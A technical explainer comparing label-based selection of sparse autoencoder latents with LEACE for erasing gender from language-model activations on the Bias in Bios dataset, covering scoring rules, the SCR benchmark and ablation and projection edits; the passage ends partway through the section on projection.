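# Choosing sparse autoencoder latents with a few attribute labels, compared with LEACE on the same labels

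## The task and the two ways of using attribute labels

Concept erasure techniques remove one property from a machine learning model's internal representation of its input while changing the rest as little as possible. The property might be the gender of a person in a text, or the language or source of a document. People remove it for fairness, or because it interferes with a task, as when a search tool groups documents by language although its users care about subject. Two techniques can start from the same examples labeled for the unwanted property. One uses a sparse autoencoder to break the representation into many small parts and deletes the parts associated with the labels. The other, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), computes a single correction directly from the labels, without an autoencoder. LEACE is much simpler, so the autoencoder is worth using only if it does something better.

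### Professors and nurses

The usual test case is a dataset of online biographies from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers searched a web archive for lines that open with a name, then "is a", then an occupation, and collected 397,340 English biographies across 28 occupations. A classifier must predict the occupation from all the text after that first sentence. In their made-up example, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse, and the classifier should predict "nurse" from text about her university and her experience with surgery and patient support. Because people usually write such biographies in the third person, the pronouns provide a gender label for each one. The label is binary, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

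Deleting gendered words is an obvious remedy for gender bias, but the remaining text can still reveal gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "mrs", then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. A simple word-count model was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Words like "husband" and "women" still revealed gender, and so many words correlate with it that deleting them all is not feasible, so removing gender requires looking further inside the model.

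In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the biographies to build a deliberately hard case. They trained a profession classifier on only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier that detected women would score exactly as well in training as one that detected nurses. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. In the worst of the four groups, its accuracy on profession was 24.4%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0%, so the information about profession was available.

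The target is the property the user wants to keep and predict, in this case occupation. The attribute is the property to remove, here gender. A spurious correlation is a link between the two that holds in the training data but not in the data where the classifier will be used. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input at a given layer. Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and averaged its activations over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each biography to get one vector $x$ per person. A probe is a linear classifier on such vectors. It has a weight vector $w$ and a constant $c$, and it predicts "nurse" if $w \cdot x + c$ is positive.

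The professor/nurse classifier is a probe. Marks and colleagues kept the language model frozen and fitted only $w$ and $c$. One can therefore debias the classifier by editing $x$ before applying the probe, without retraining anything. A separate probe for gender on the same vectors measures how much gender information they contain.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

The single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, because each one tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

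$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The encoder, on the left, computes a long vector $h$ and sets its negative entries to zero. Each entry $h_i$ is the activation value of one latent, an item in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each value by that latent's decoder direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_D$) and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The first term of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total activity, which drives most latents to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a common variant called TopK, which drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest values.

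No attribute or target label appears anywhere in this. The training data are just activations.

The reconstruction is never perfect. What the SAE fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(x)$, so that exactly

$$x = \sum_i h_i d_i + b_D + \varepsilon(x).$$

The SAEs of Marks and colleagues had 64 latents per activation dimension. On the vectors passed from one layer to the next, an average of 54 to 108 latents were active, depending on the layer. The error accounted for 1–15% of the variance, depending on where in the model the SAE was trained. Although this share is small, a probe may still find gender in the error, and deleting latents does not remove information held there.

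Putting the decomposition into the probe's formula shows why it might help with erasure:

$$w \cdot x + c = \sum_i h_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot b_D + w \cdot \varepsilon(x) + c.$$

Each latent adds its activation times a fixed number, $w \cdot d_i$, to the classifier's score. This also holds after averaging over tokens, because the decoder is linear. Suppose a latent is active on feminine pronouns and its direction pushes the score towards "nurse". Setting that latent to zero removes only its term from the score. If the remaining terms concern hospitals, patients and lecture halls, the score then depends on those.

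### Two edits from one set of labels

Suppose someone labels a set of biographies for gender. The set has to include some male nurses or female professors, because gender and occupation are perfectly correlated in the original training data. With only those data, any method for removing one would also remove the other. Marks and colleagues call data that separate the two "disambiguating."

Karvonen and colleagues' version of supervised selection uses such labels to train a probe to predict gender. It scores every latent by how strongly that latent affects the probe's output, then selects the $N$ latents with the largest absolute scores. It sets these to zero, decodes the rest, and adds back the original reconstruction error. The biased occupation classifier is then applied to the edited activation. The benchmark tries values of $N$ from 5 to 500 and reports its main results at $N = 20$.

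LEACE uses the same pairs of activation and label but needs no dictionary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at the attribute if and only if every class has the same average activation. LEACE makes these averages equal using the affine edit (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant) that moves the activations as little as possible, which can be computed directly from a formula. For a two-valued attribute such as gender, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the edit removes at most one direction after the activations are rescaled to have equal variance in all directions.

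Supervised selection uses the labels to choose from the latents the SAE has already learned, so it cannot select a direction missing from that set. LEACE uses the labels to compute the direction itself, which can be any direction. LEACE also applies the same linear map to every biography, whereas zeroing a latent changes only the biographies in which it was active.

### Why add an autoencoder, and what the labels give away

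One attraction of SAEs is that they can be trained on ordinary text without labels. Marks and colleagues trained each of theirs on about 2 billion tokens of it. If an SAE already contains a clean latent for gender, a few labelled examples might be enough to find it, whereas estimating a direction from scratch could take many more. This needs testing. Training an SAE also takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once for each model, and other people have already published trained SAEs for some models.

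The other advantage of latents is that people can interpret them by looking at the passages that activate them most. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of latents and the model's own neurons from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8, compared with 32.6 for neurons. The gap was wider among the 30 units with the most influence on the biography classifier, at 81.5 compared with 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and a more general group would probably have disagreed more.

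SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), the method that made this case well known, depends entirely on the latents being readable. A person reads the latents the classifier relies on and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the target. For the professors and nurses, the researchers read 67 latents and judged 55 of them irrelevant. They used no gender labels and did not need to know beforehand that gender was the problem. According to Marks and colleagues, this set SHIFT apart from nearly all earlier work, which needed disambiguating labels. They listed LEACE among the methods that need them.

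Supervised selection needs the same kind of labels as LEACE, so it has to compete with LEACE. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the 55 latents that mattered most for gender, then ablated them to get a result they could compare with their human judges' selections. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned this procedure into an automatic test of SAE quality called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They say explicitly that they were not trying to improve on the state of the art in concept erasure. A higher SCR score therefore means that one SAE separates gender from occupation better than another, but it is no evidence that someone with gender labels should prefer an SAE to LEACE.

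There are also general reasons for doubt. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at discovering concepts nobody had thought to specify, and weaker at acting on known concepts. They cite, among other evidence, a comparison by other researchers on 113 classification tasks, where classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the raw activations. They attribute this to the reconstruction holding less information than the original activations. Gender in the biographies starts as an unknown concept, which the person reading the latents has to notice, and becomes a known one once someone supplies labels for it.

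The argument applies only partly to erasure, because detecting a concept differs from removing it, and an edit that adds the reconstruction error back keeps what the SAE failed to reproduce. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that SAE results on known concepts have been improving. Still, given their distinction, those who favor using an SAE for erasure have to show that it works.

### What would count as an advantage

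Label-selected latents could be better than LEACE in four ways, and they need not come together.

The chosen latents could leave less of the attribute behind than LEACE does. To test this, a new classifier is trained to recover gender from the edited activations. Linear leakage is what a linear classifier recovers, and nonlinear leakage is what a more flexible one, such as a small neural network, recovers. On the data used to fit it, LEACE already keeps a linear classifier's expected loss at the level of a constant guess, and no choice of latents can improve on that. (The guarantee covers only loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank people by gender somewhat better than chance when the averages are equal.) Any gain must therefore come on new examples or in nonlinear leakage. There is plenty of room to reduce nonlinear leakage. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues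 (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, found that much of it can remain when linear leakage is close to chance. SCR doesn't measure leakage, only the original classifier's accuracy. An occupation classifier may stop relying on gender while gender stays perfectly recoverable from the activations.

SAE latents could do less damage to the target than LEACE does. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT activations from the biographies, with all the professions included. Accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Bias, measured as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. An SAE edit that did no damage would save only two points of accuracy here. Damage can also appear in tasks that nobody considered when fitting the edit, and Kiepura and colleagues found that suppressing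 an attribute more strongly does not necessarily make the representation more useful. A comparison therefore has to report both leakage and damage.

Choosing sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents could require fewer labels than fitting LEACE. This is the most likely place for the SAE's unlabelled training data to help, if it helps at all. A fair test gives both methods the same labelled examples, then reduces the number of examples. The SCR test in *SAEBench* uses 4,000 training texts, so its scores don't show what happens with fifty.

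Finally, an edit made with latents could be interpretable. LEACE produces a matrix, with no description of the direction it removes. A person can review a list of 20 latents in an afternoon and remove one if it is active on hospital wards rather than on women. This advantage exists only if someone reviews the latents, which is work that supervised selection was supposed to save.

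## How labels are used to rank latents

Supervised selection picks 20 latents for someone to review from a dictionary of thousands. Every scoring rule it can use starts from the same table, with one row per biography, one column per latent and a gender label for each row. Each latent's entry is usually its activation averaged over the biography's tokens.

### Difference of mean activations

The simplest rule compares a latent's average activation in the two classes:

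$$\Delta = a_{pos} - a_{neg}$$

Here $a_{pos}$ is the latent's mean activation over the biographies of women and $a_{neg}$ its mean over those of men. The latents with the largest absolute differences rank first. The rule requires no training and treats each latent separately, so it takes little compute even for a very large dictionary. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues use it to pick latents for a test of how well one, two or five latents can detect a concept. They chose it because earlier work had found it about as good as more complex methods. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* applies the same rule to 113 classification datasets, keeping the top 16 or 128 latents and training a classifier on them.

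Ranking by $\Delta$ can favor a less predictive latent, because a mean combines how often a latent is active with how strongly. Suppose one latent has activation 0.5 on every woman and zero on every man, giving $\Delta = 0.5$. Another has activation 20 on 5% of women and zero on everyone else, giving $\Delta = 1.0$. The second ranks higher, although the first identifies everyone's gender and the second misses 95% of the women.

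The rule also does not use the decoder direction. If all decoder directions have length 1, an activation of 2 adds a vector of length 2 for any latent, so comparing mean activations across latents is reasonable. Without this normalization, the ranking partly reflects the arbitrary scale of each latent's activations.

### Mutual information between firing and label

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Kiepura and colleagues apply it to whether a latent is active at all. Let $f$ be 1 if the latent is active on a document and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be the label. Then

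$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{f}\sum_{y} p(f,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(f,y)}{p(f)\,p(y)},$$

where each $p$ is a share of the labelled documents. The score is zero if firing and label are independent. With two classes of equal size it can reach 1 bit, which means that firing reveals the label exactly. In the example above, the latent active on every woman scores 1 bit and the one active on 5% of women scores about 0.025, so the order reverses. The formula also works unchanged for attributes with more than two values, such as language.

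A latent's score cannot exceed the entropy of its own firing, which is low for a latent that is nearly always on or nearly always off. A latent that fires on 1% of documents can score at most 0.08 bits, however reliable it is. Kiepura and colleagues give a score of zero to any latent that fires on fewer than 2% or more than 98% of the training documents. Their main dictionaries had 3,072 latents, and only 64 to 200 passed this cutoff in the fits they checked. The cutoff makes sense statistically because a latent that fires on three biographies can easily look gendered by chance. But it also discards rare latents that might be quite informative together, such as latents for individual first names.

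Treating firing as on or off ignores how strongly a latent fires. A latent that fires for everyone, but twice as strongly for women, scores zero. This matters more when activations are averaged over tokens, because a latent that fires on a single word of a biography has an average above zero and so counts as on. Kiepura and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by training their SAEs on document embeddings, which have one vector per document.

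### Wasserstein distance between the classes

Another option is to compare the whole distribution of a latent's values in each class. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with a rule called Stylist, which one of them had earlier helped to design for novelty detection. They use it to find gender latents in the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in a shared space. Stylist scores a latent by the Wasserstein distance between its values in the two classes, and averages over pairs of classes if there are more than two. For single numbers the distance is

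$$W = \int \lvert F_{pos}(t) - F_{neg}(t) \rvert \, dt,$$

where $F_{pos}(t)$ and $F_{neg}(t)$ are the shares of each class with values at or below $t$. Equivalently, it is the average distance by which one would have to move the values of one class to turn them into those of the other.

This distance is never smaller than the absolute difference in means, and the two are equal if one distribution is a shifted copy of the other. The distance can be larger when the classes differ in spread. For example, if a latent has the value 1 for every man, 0 for half the women and 2 for the other half, it reveals gender perfectly. The distance is 1, but the difference in means gives the latent a score of zero.

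Bărbălau and colleagues compute the distance on preactivations, the encoder's outputs before the SAE sets small or negative values to zero. A latent can therefore rank high because of differences below its firing threshold, where its activation is already zero and zeroing it would change nothing. Preactivations are a sensible choice for their own removal method, which works with the encoder's weights. On photographs of faces, ranking by this distance led to better debiasing than ranking by probe weights. For zeroing latents, the final activations are a better basis for the distance.

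### Weights of a probe trained on the latents

The rules so far score latents one at a time. Another rule trains a single probe on all the latents to predict gender from $\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i h_i$, then ranks them by absolute weight $\lvert\beta_i\rvert$. Bărbălau and colleagues test this rule too, again on preactivations. Because the probe's weights are fitted together, a latent that adds no information beyond the others can get a weight near zero. This is useful for prediction but risky for erasure, since the redundant latent still contains information about gender after the others are deleted.

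Correlated latents also make the weights unstable. If a latent for "she" and a latent for "her" always had equal activations, only the sum of their weights would affect the prediction, so the weight pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) would fit the data equally well. Real latents are rarely identical, but strong correlation has a similar effect. In ordinary linear regression with two predictors, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the variance of each weight by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 10 for a correlation of 0.95 and about 50 for 0.99. A probe trained on a new sample of biographies could rank the latents quite differently while making almost the same predictions.

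SAEs are likely to contain related latents. Karvonen and colleagues cite research showing that larger dictionaries tend to split one concept into several narrower latents. They also describe feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate on some cases because a more specific latent covers them. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might activate on 95% of such words but not on an arbitrary 5%. Another difficulty with large dictionaries is that an unpenalized probe can have far more weights than examples. With 65,000 latents and 4,000 labelled texts, infinitely many combinations of weights typically fit the training labels perfectly.

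A penalty picks one of those combinations, and its form affects the ranking:

- An L2 penalty, on the sum of squared weights, divides the weight equally between identical latents. A concept spread over ten latents then gets ten small weights, and all ten may rank below a single latent that matters less.
- An L1 penalty, on the sum of absolute weights, sets most weights to exactly zero and so produces a short list. But it charges the same for (2, 0) as for (1, 1), so small accidents in the data can decide which of two near-duplicates survives. The other one stays in the activation after the edit.

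*Making linear probes interpretable* describes a probe trained with a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties, with the proportions chosen by five-fold cross-validation. The resulting probe had 82 latents with nonzero weights. Such a mixture tends to keep correlated latents together while still dropping most latents in the dictionary, which suits erasure better than L1 alone.

A latent's weight also depends on the scale of its activations. A latent whose activation never exceeds 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one that reaches 1 to have the same effect, so the latents' activations should be scaled to equal variance before their weights are compared.

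### The attribution score

Karvonen and colleagues combine the difference in means with a probe trained on the original activations. If the probe has weight vector $P$ and a latent has decoder direction $d$, the latent's attribution score is

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(a_{pos} - a_{neg}).$$

The first factor, the probe alignment, is how much one unit of the latent's activation adds to the probe's output. The second is the difference in means described earlier. Karvonen and colleagues include it to filter out latents that are often active, but equally so in both classes.

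The score has an exact meaning. Splitting the gender probe's output by latent, as before, and subtracting the average for men from the average for women gives

$$P \cdot (\bar{x}_{pos} - \bar{x}_{neg}) = \sum_i (d_i \cdot P)(a_{pos,i} - a_{neg,i}) + P \cdot (\bar{\varepsilon}_{pos} - \bar{\varepsilon}_{neg}).$$

The average gap between women and men in the probe's output is the sum of the latents' attribution scores and a contribution from the reconstruction error. Setting a latent to zero changes the gap by exactly that latent's score. The reconstruction error's contribution stays the same whichever latents are chosen.

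This works only if the probe reads the same layer that the SAE reconstructs. Otherwise, the rest of the model lies between the latent and the probe, and the latent's effect on the probe is no longer a fixed number. In that case, Karvonen and colleagues recommend attribution patching, which estimates the effect from gradients and requires extra passes through the model. SHIFT originally used SAEs at many places in the model. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, it scored latents with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path between two values.

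Like the difference in means, attribution does not account for spread. It also depends on how the probe was trained. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports that SCR results depend heavily on the L1 penalty and batch size used for the probes. On synthetic data, where the true quality of each SAE was known, raising the batch size from 16 to 64 substantially weakened the link between SCR scores and quality.

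### Three latents that the rules rank differently

This example uses three invented latents and equal numbers of women and men. Latent A activates very strongly but on few women, B activates on many women and some men, and C activates on about half of each group.

| Latent | Active on women / men | Activation when active | Difference in means | Probe alignment | Attribution score | Mutual information (bits) |
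|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% / 0% | 20 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.052 |
| B | 60% / 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.214 |
| C | 51% / 50% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | below 0.001 |

The difference in means ranks A first because a few very large activations raise its average. The Wasserstein distance on these activations gives the same order. Mutual information ranks B first because knowing whether B is active gives the most information about a person's gender.

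Probe alignment alone puts C first, although C barely differs between women and men. A probe can use such a direction to cancel noise in another one, for instance to correct for the length of a biography. A probe trained directly on the latents would also put C first if it learned the same weights, but it may learn different ones.

The attribution score also ranks B first, but for a different reason than mutual information does. B differs moderately between the classes, and the probe responds to it. A differs a lot, but the probe hardly responds to it. The probe responds strongly to C, but C contributes almost nothing to the gap between the classes.

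Latents can be ranked by how well they detect an attribute or by how much they affect a particular probe. The difference in means, mutual information and Wasserstein distance measure detection without a probe. The attribution score measures how much one given probe depends on a latent. Ranking by the weights of a probe trained on the latents falls between these approaches, because it measures what a latent adds to detection beyond what the other latents provide.

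The right kind of rule depends on the purpose. Deleting B narrows the existing probe's gap by 0.30, compared with 0.10 for A, so attribution suits someone who wants to correct a classifier already in use. But after B is deleted, A still reveals the gender of every woman on whom it is active, and a new classifier could give A's direction more weight than the old one did. If the aim is to stop anyone recovering gender from the activations, a high detection score is at least as relevant.

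The choice of probe matters even when the goal is to correct a classifier. SHIFT scores latents by their effect on the occupation classifier that needs debiasing. This would give high ranks to latents for hospitals as well as latents for women, so SHIFT relies on a person to inspect the latents and separate the two. Ranking by a gender probe avoids this inspection but assumes that the occupation classifier picks up gender through the same latents as the gender probe.

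### Signed and absolute scores

An attribution score can be negative. Suppose a fourth latent, D, is more active on women by 0.8 but has an alignment of −0.25, so it pushes the probe towards "man". Its score is −0.20. Ranking by absolute value puts D second, behind B and ahead of A. But deleting B and D would narrow the probe's gap by only 0.10, compared with 0.40 for B and A, because removing D widens the gap by 0.20.

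For SCR, Karvonen and colleagues use absolute scores. This is defensible for erasure, since D carries information about gender whatever the sign of its score. They use signed scores for a related benchmark, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which checks whether deleting the latents for one class damages that class's probe while leaving the others intact. They say they use signed scores there because they want only latents that actively contribute to the class.

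The sign of the attribution score shows whether a latent pushes the probe towards or away from the class on which it is more active. For example, a latent that is more active on men and pushes the probe towards "man" has two negative factors and hence a positive score. The sign of the difference in means shows which class the latent is more active on.

### Which rule SCR uses

Published descriptions of SCR differ on how it ranks latents. According to both *SAEBench* and the 2024 paper that introduced SCR, it ranks them by absolute attribution to a probe trained on the unwanted attribute. Chanin, a co-author of *SAEBench*, writes in the 2026 audit that SCR takes the latents with the largest difference in mean activation. In the example above, ranking by attribution would delete B, while ranking by difference in mean activation would delete A.

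The two descriptions probably differ only in wording. Chanin compared the audit's results with the scores published for *SAEBench* on the same SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model. With ten latents deleted, the audit gave an average SCR score of 0.287, and the published score was 0.284. Two different rankings could produce such close scores by coincidence, but it is more likely that one program was described in two ways. The difference in means is one factor of the attribution score, so a short summary could easily leave out the other. The original papers' formula is the safer guide, and a new comparison should state which rule it uses.

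### A learned mask

One can also select latents directly through training. *SAEBench* does this with a learned binary mask for RAVEL, a test of whether someone can change one fact in a model without disturbing related facts. For example, the edited model should treat Paris as a city in Japan but still complete the sentence about its language with "French". Karvonen and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues, who created RAVEL, had selected latents with a linear probe, which the mask replaces.

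The mask has one entry $m_i$ per latent and mixes the latent's values for two cities:

$$h_i' = (1 - m_i)\,h_i^{\text{Paris}} + m_i\,h_i^{\text{Tokyo}}.$$

The SAE decodes the mixed values, and the language model continues from the result. Training adjusts the mask to change the country while preserving the other attributes. At first, the mask's entries can take any value between 0 and 1, but a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.0001 gradually forces each towards 0 or 1. The finished mask is a list of latents to swap. For erasure, one could use zeros instead of Tokyo's values.

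Unlike the scoring rules, a mask evaluates latents together, so it can select a pair that has no effect unless both change. It also counts damage to other attributes during selection, whereas the scoring rules consider only the target attribute and may choose a latent that matters even more for occupation. A mask needs more data and computation, however. *SAEBench* trains the mask on 7,000 examples, half for changing the fact and half for preserving others, and has to run the language model to do so.

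Results on RAVEL also give a rough idea of how much performance is lost when a method can use only an SAE's latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained a mask jointly with a method that learns its own directions, and the combination scored 0.87 on a scale that averages successful changes and preserved facts. Chanin measured 0.71 and 0.70 for masks over the latents of two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The comparison is imperfect because the first method trained for ten passes through the data and the masks for only two, and because RAVEL swaps facts instead of erasing them. Still, the results favor learning a direction over choosing from a fixed dictionary when labels are plentiful.

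### How many latents to delete

Every rule except the mask and the L1 probe ranks all the latents without setting how many to delete. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of deleted latents, $N$, until different SAEs got significantly different scores. This suits a benchmark meant to distinguish SAEs, but it doesn't establish how many latents to delete for good erasure. They found that larger models needed a larger $N$, and called the best choice an open problem because even a good SAE has no obvious correct number of latents for a concept.

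Their main results in 2024 used up to 50 latents. *SAEBench* uses 20 for its main results because that is a practical number for a person to inspect. Patterns were similar from 5 to 50 latents, but the ranking of SAE designs no longer held at 500. Chanin gives 10 as the standard setting.

The choice makes a large difference to the result. An SCR score is the share of a biased classifier's lost accuracy that deletion recovers, where 1 would match a classifier trained directly on the target. Chanin measured it on four published SAEs, averaging over five random seeds:

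| SAE | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 0.215 | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.181 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 latents | 0.079 | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.182 | 0.227 | 0.241 |

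For all four SAEs, deleting 20 latents recovers less of the lost accuracy than deleting 50. The smaller Gemma dictionary does best at 50 and the larger one at 100, which is consistent with larger dictionaries splitting gender over more latents. For three of the SAEs, the score falls again when 500 latents are deleted, presumably because latents far down the list matter more for the target than for the attribute. No SAE recovers half of the lost accuracy at any setting.

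A large $N$ also makes SCR a less reliable measure of the quality of the SAE itself. On Chanin's synthetic data, the rank correlation between SCR score and the accuracy of an SAE's directions was +0.65 at $N = 10$ latents, −0.15 at 100 and −0.64 at 500. Even at 10, a perfect SAE built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

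Someone who wants to erase gender can choose $N$ by setting aside some labelled biographies, deleting more and more latents, and stopping when leakage no longer falls or accuracy on occupation starts to drop. This is reasonable, but it leaves fewer labels for ranking the latents, and the biographies set aside need occupation labels as well as gender labels. With fifty labelled biographies, setting aside twenty leaves thirty for the ranking. LEACE has no $N$ to choose, so it can use all fifty.

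## How the chosen latents are removed

Once the latents are chosen, there are several ways to edit the activation. The simplest sets the latents to zero. Others use projection to remove the activation's components along directions taken from the SAE's weights. The choice of edit matters a lot. In an experiment on photographs of faces, described below, two edits based on the same 16 latents left hair-color classification at 0.53 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

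### Zero ablation, with and without the reconstruction error

If $S$ is the set of chosen latents, the edit used in SCR, which restores the reconstruction error, is

$$x' = \sum_{i \notin S} h_i d_i + b_D + \varepsilon(x) = x - \sum_{i \in S} h_i d_i.$$

The right-hand side follows from the exact decomposition of $x$ given earlier. Zero ablation with the error restored just subtracts the chosen latents' contributions from the original activation.

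Leaving the error out gives a different edit:

$$x'' = \sum_{i \notin S} h_i d_i + b_D = x - \sum_{i \in S} h_i d_i - \varepsilon(x).$$

Dropping the SAE's reconstruction error changes practically every activation, even if $S$ is empty. Karvonen and colleagues add the error back in SCR to confine the edit to the chosen latents, because the error can be large enough to have its own effects. They leave it out for RAVEL, the test of changing single facts, because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02. In erasure, dropping the error removes any gender information it contains, along with any occupation information that the SAE failed to reproduce.

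Bărbălau and colleagues' version of zero ablation is the same edit as in SCR, because the formula in their appendix subtracts the chosen latents from the original input. Their name for it, "masked reconstruction", could wrongly suggest that it leaves out the reconstruction error.

To remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, *SAEBench* sets the chosen latents to large negative values, rather than zero, whenever they activate. This would be a poor way to hide an attribute. If the latents are active mainly on women's biographies, the representations of those biographies would shift strongly in the opposite direction, and a new classifier could use that shift to identify them.

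### What zero ablation leaves behind

Averaging the edited activations separately for women and men shows where gender can survive:

$$\bar{x}'_{pos} - \bar{x}'_{neg} = \sum_{i \notin S} (a_{pos,i} - a_{neg,i})\, d_i + (\bar{\varepsilon}_{pos} - \bar{\varepsilon}_{neg}).$$

A linear classifier can recover gender unless this difference is zero. The sum covers every unchosen latent, and the last term is the part of the difference that comes from the reconstruction error. The selection process does not make the sum and the last term cancel.

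Karvonen and colleagues use zero ablation in their benchmark partly because it is demanding. Changing a few important latents can alter a model's behavior even when a concept is spread over many, but setting latents to zero removes the concept's influence completely only if the list includes all the latents that represent it. This requirement makes zero ablation a good test of whether a concept is concentrated in a few of an SAE's latents, but it is a drawback for someone who simply wants to erase gender.

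Adding latents to the list cannot remove anything in the reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. If the error were unstructured noise, the map would have explained almost none. Engels and colleagues conclude that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

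The experiment did not test for gender or any other particular attribute, so it shows only that the error could contain linear information about one. Anyone with gender labels can check directly by training a gender probe on $\varepsilon(x)$ alone. A larger dictionary should help somewhat, because the linearly predictable share of the error was lower in SAEs with more latents. But the larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly, and when Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trend, some linear error remained even at very large sizes.

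### Feature splitting and absorption

Attribute information also ends up in unchosen latents because of how SAEs divide concepts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies two ways this happens, using a word's first letter as the concept because the right answer is always known.

Feature splitting divides one concept among several narrower latents. In one published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with an uppercase "L", so removing "starts with L" requires deleting both. Splitting mainly affects how many latents to delete, since each one is still recognizable and a scoring rule can find it.

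Feature absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over from a general one on some examples, is harder to deal with. In another SAE for the same model, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens starting with "S" but doesn't activate on "short". Latent 1085, which activates on variants of the word "short", also carries the "starts with S" information. Its decoder direction is only about a fifth as aligned with an "S" probe as the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the probe direction. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating latent 1085 on this token hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent.

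SAEs learn this because of the penalty on activity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1 whenever the word is "short". With a separate latent for each, total activity is 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known concepts. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, more often in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents.

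Many narrower concepts imply a gender in this way. As a hypothetical example, an SAE could learn a latent for "actress" whose direction combines acting with being female, and a latent for women that does not activate on that word. Deleting the latent for women would then not remove gender from actresses' biographies. Gender could be removed by deleting the "actress" latent, but this would also remove the best evidence of the person's occupation. A scoring rule is unlikely to pick the "actress" latent anyway, because it is active on few biographies and so contributes little to the average gap between women and men. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only for spelling, so how much it affects gender latents is untested.

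SCR results are consistent with the problem. Karvonen and colleagues found that with a fixed number of deletions, scores fell for most SAE designs as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The decline generally persisted when they varied the number of deletions, which suggests that it didn't happen only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that splitting or absorption caused it. The main exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns concepts at several levels of generality at once. Its scores generally improved with size, and its absorption got only slightly worse.

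### Projecting off decoder directions

Projection removes everything in an activation that lies along a given direction. For one latent with decoder direction $d$, the edit is

$$x' = x - \frac{d \cdot x}{d \cdot d}\, d.$$

For several latents, let $D_S$ be the matrix whose columns are their decoder directions. Then

$$x' = x - D_S (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} D_S^\top x,$$

where the inverse prevents double counting if the directions overlap.

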